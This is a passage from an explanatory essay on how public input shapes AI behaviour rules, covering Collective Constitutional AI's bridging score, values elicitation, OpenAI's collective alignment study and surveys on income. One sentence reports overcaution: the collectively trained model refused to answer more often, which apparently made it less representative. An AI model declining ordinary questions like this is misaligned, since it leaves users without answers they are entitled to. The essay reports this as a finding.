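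A written list of principles or a fixed floor can also go out of date. A distributional target has the advantage of recording minority views that may later spread. A target built in 1987 would have included the 22% who did not say "always wrong". Repeating the survey keeps the target current, but only partly solves the problem if assistants have already influenced the answers.

### Procedures that look for agreement

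Some developers and researchers look for principles that people on different sides can accept. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The researchers sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns and scored each rule by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other supported a rule, it would score 0.67, below the effective cut-off of 0.72. The researchers trained a model on the rules that passed.

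*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises this process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than a simple majority, because a rule needs at least 72% support in both groups. But the scoring protects only groups that vote differently across many questions. If low-income people made up a tenth of each group and all opposed a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would score 0.81 and pass.

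Participants mostly agreed, with supporters of a typical rule outnumbering opponents by about seven to one. Vague wording may partly explain this, since the proposals that Klingefjord and colleagues quote from the exercise include "The AI should always do the right thing". The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on principles that Anthropic had published. It was also 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group's opinions, probably because it declined to answer more often. The researchers didn't compare votes by income or age, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups, so we can't tell from the broad agreement whether poorer participants objected to particular rules.

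Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find the values behind people's slogans. A chatbot asked participants what they would focus on when advising someone, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then read short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Participants across the political spectrum largely agreed, and 89% thought their own value's final position was fair even if others had ranked another value higher. However, GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged agreement. The method also omits conflicts it can't resolve, about 4% of cases, and provides no way to choose when one side can gain only if the other loses.

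OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company asked for public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Spec. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. An average of 80% could mean that everyone disagreed occasionally, or that a fifth of people disagreed every time. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, though it raised the possibility of several defaults for different value systems. It decided which changes to adopt through internal reviews and didn't check the final proposals with participants.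 OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public input.

People may accept a procedure even when they dislike its result. About 1,000 US online workers, who were not nationally representative, disagreed sharply about the morality of abortion. They then imagined a wiser and better-informed society reaching a conclusion opposite to their own. On average, they still agreed that democracy, expert debate or long reflection would produce good policy, though less strongly than when the outcome was left open. Most also expected these procedures to favour their own views, which may explain part of their support.

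The Collective Intelligence Project's survey provides more direct evidence on income. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services, and this preference held in every income group. But 59% of financially comfortable respondents expected to benefit from AI personally, compared with 40% of those who were struggling. The respondents were mostly young and urban, so the survey can't give reliable national figures. Still, it suggests that rich and poor people may agree on what AI's gains should pay for but differ considerably in whether they expect to share in them.
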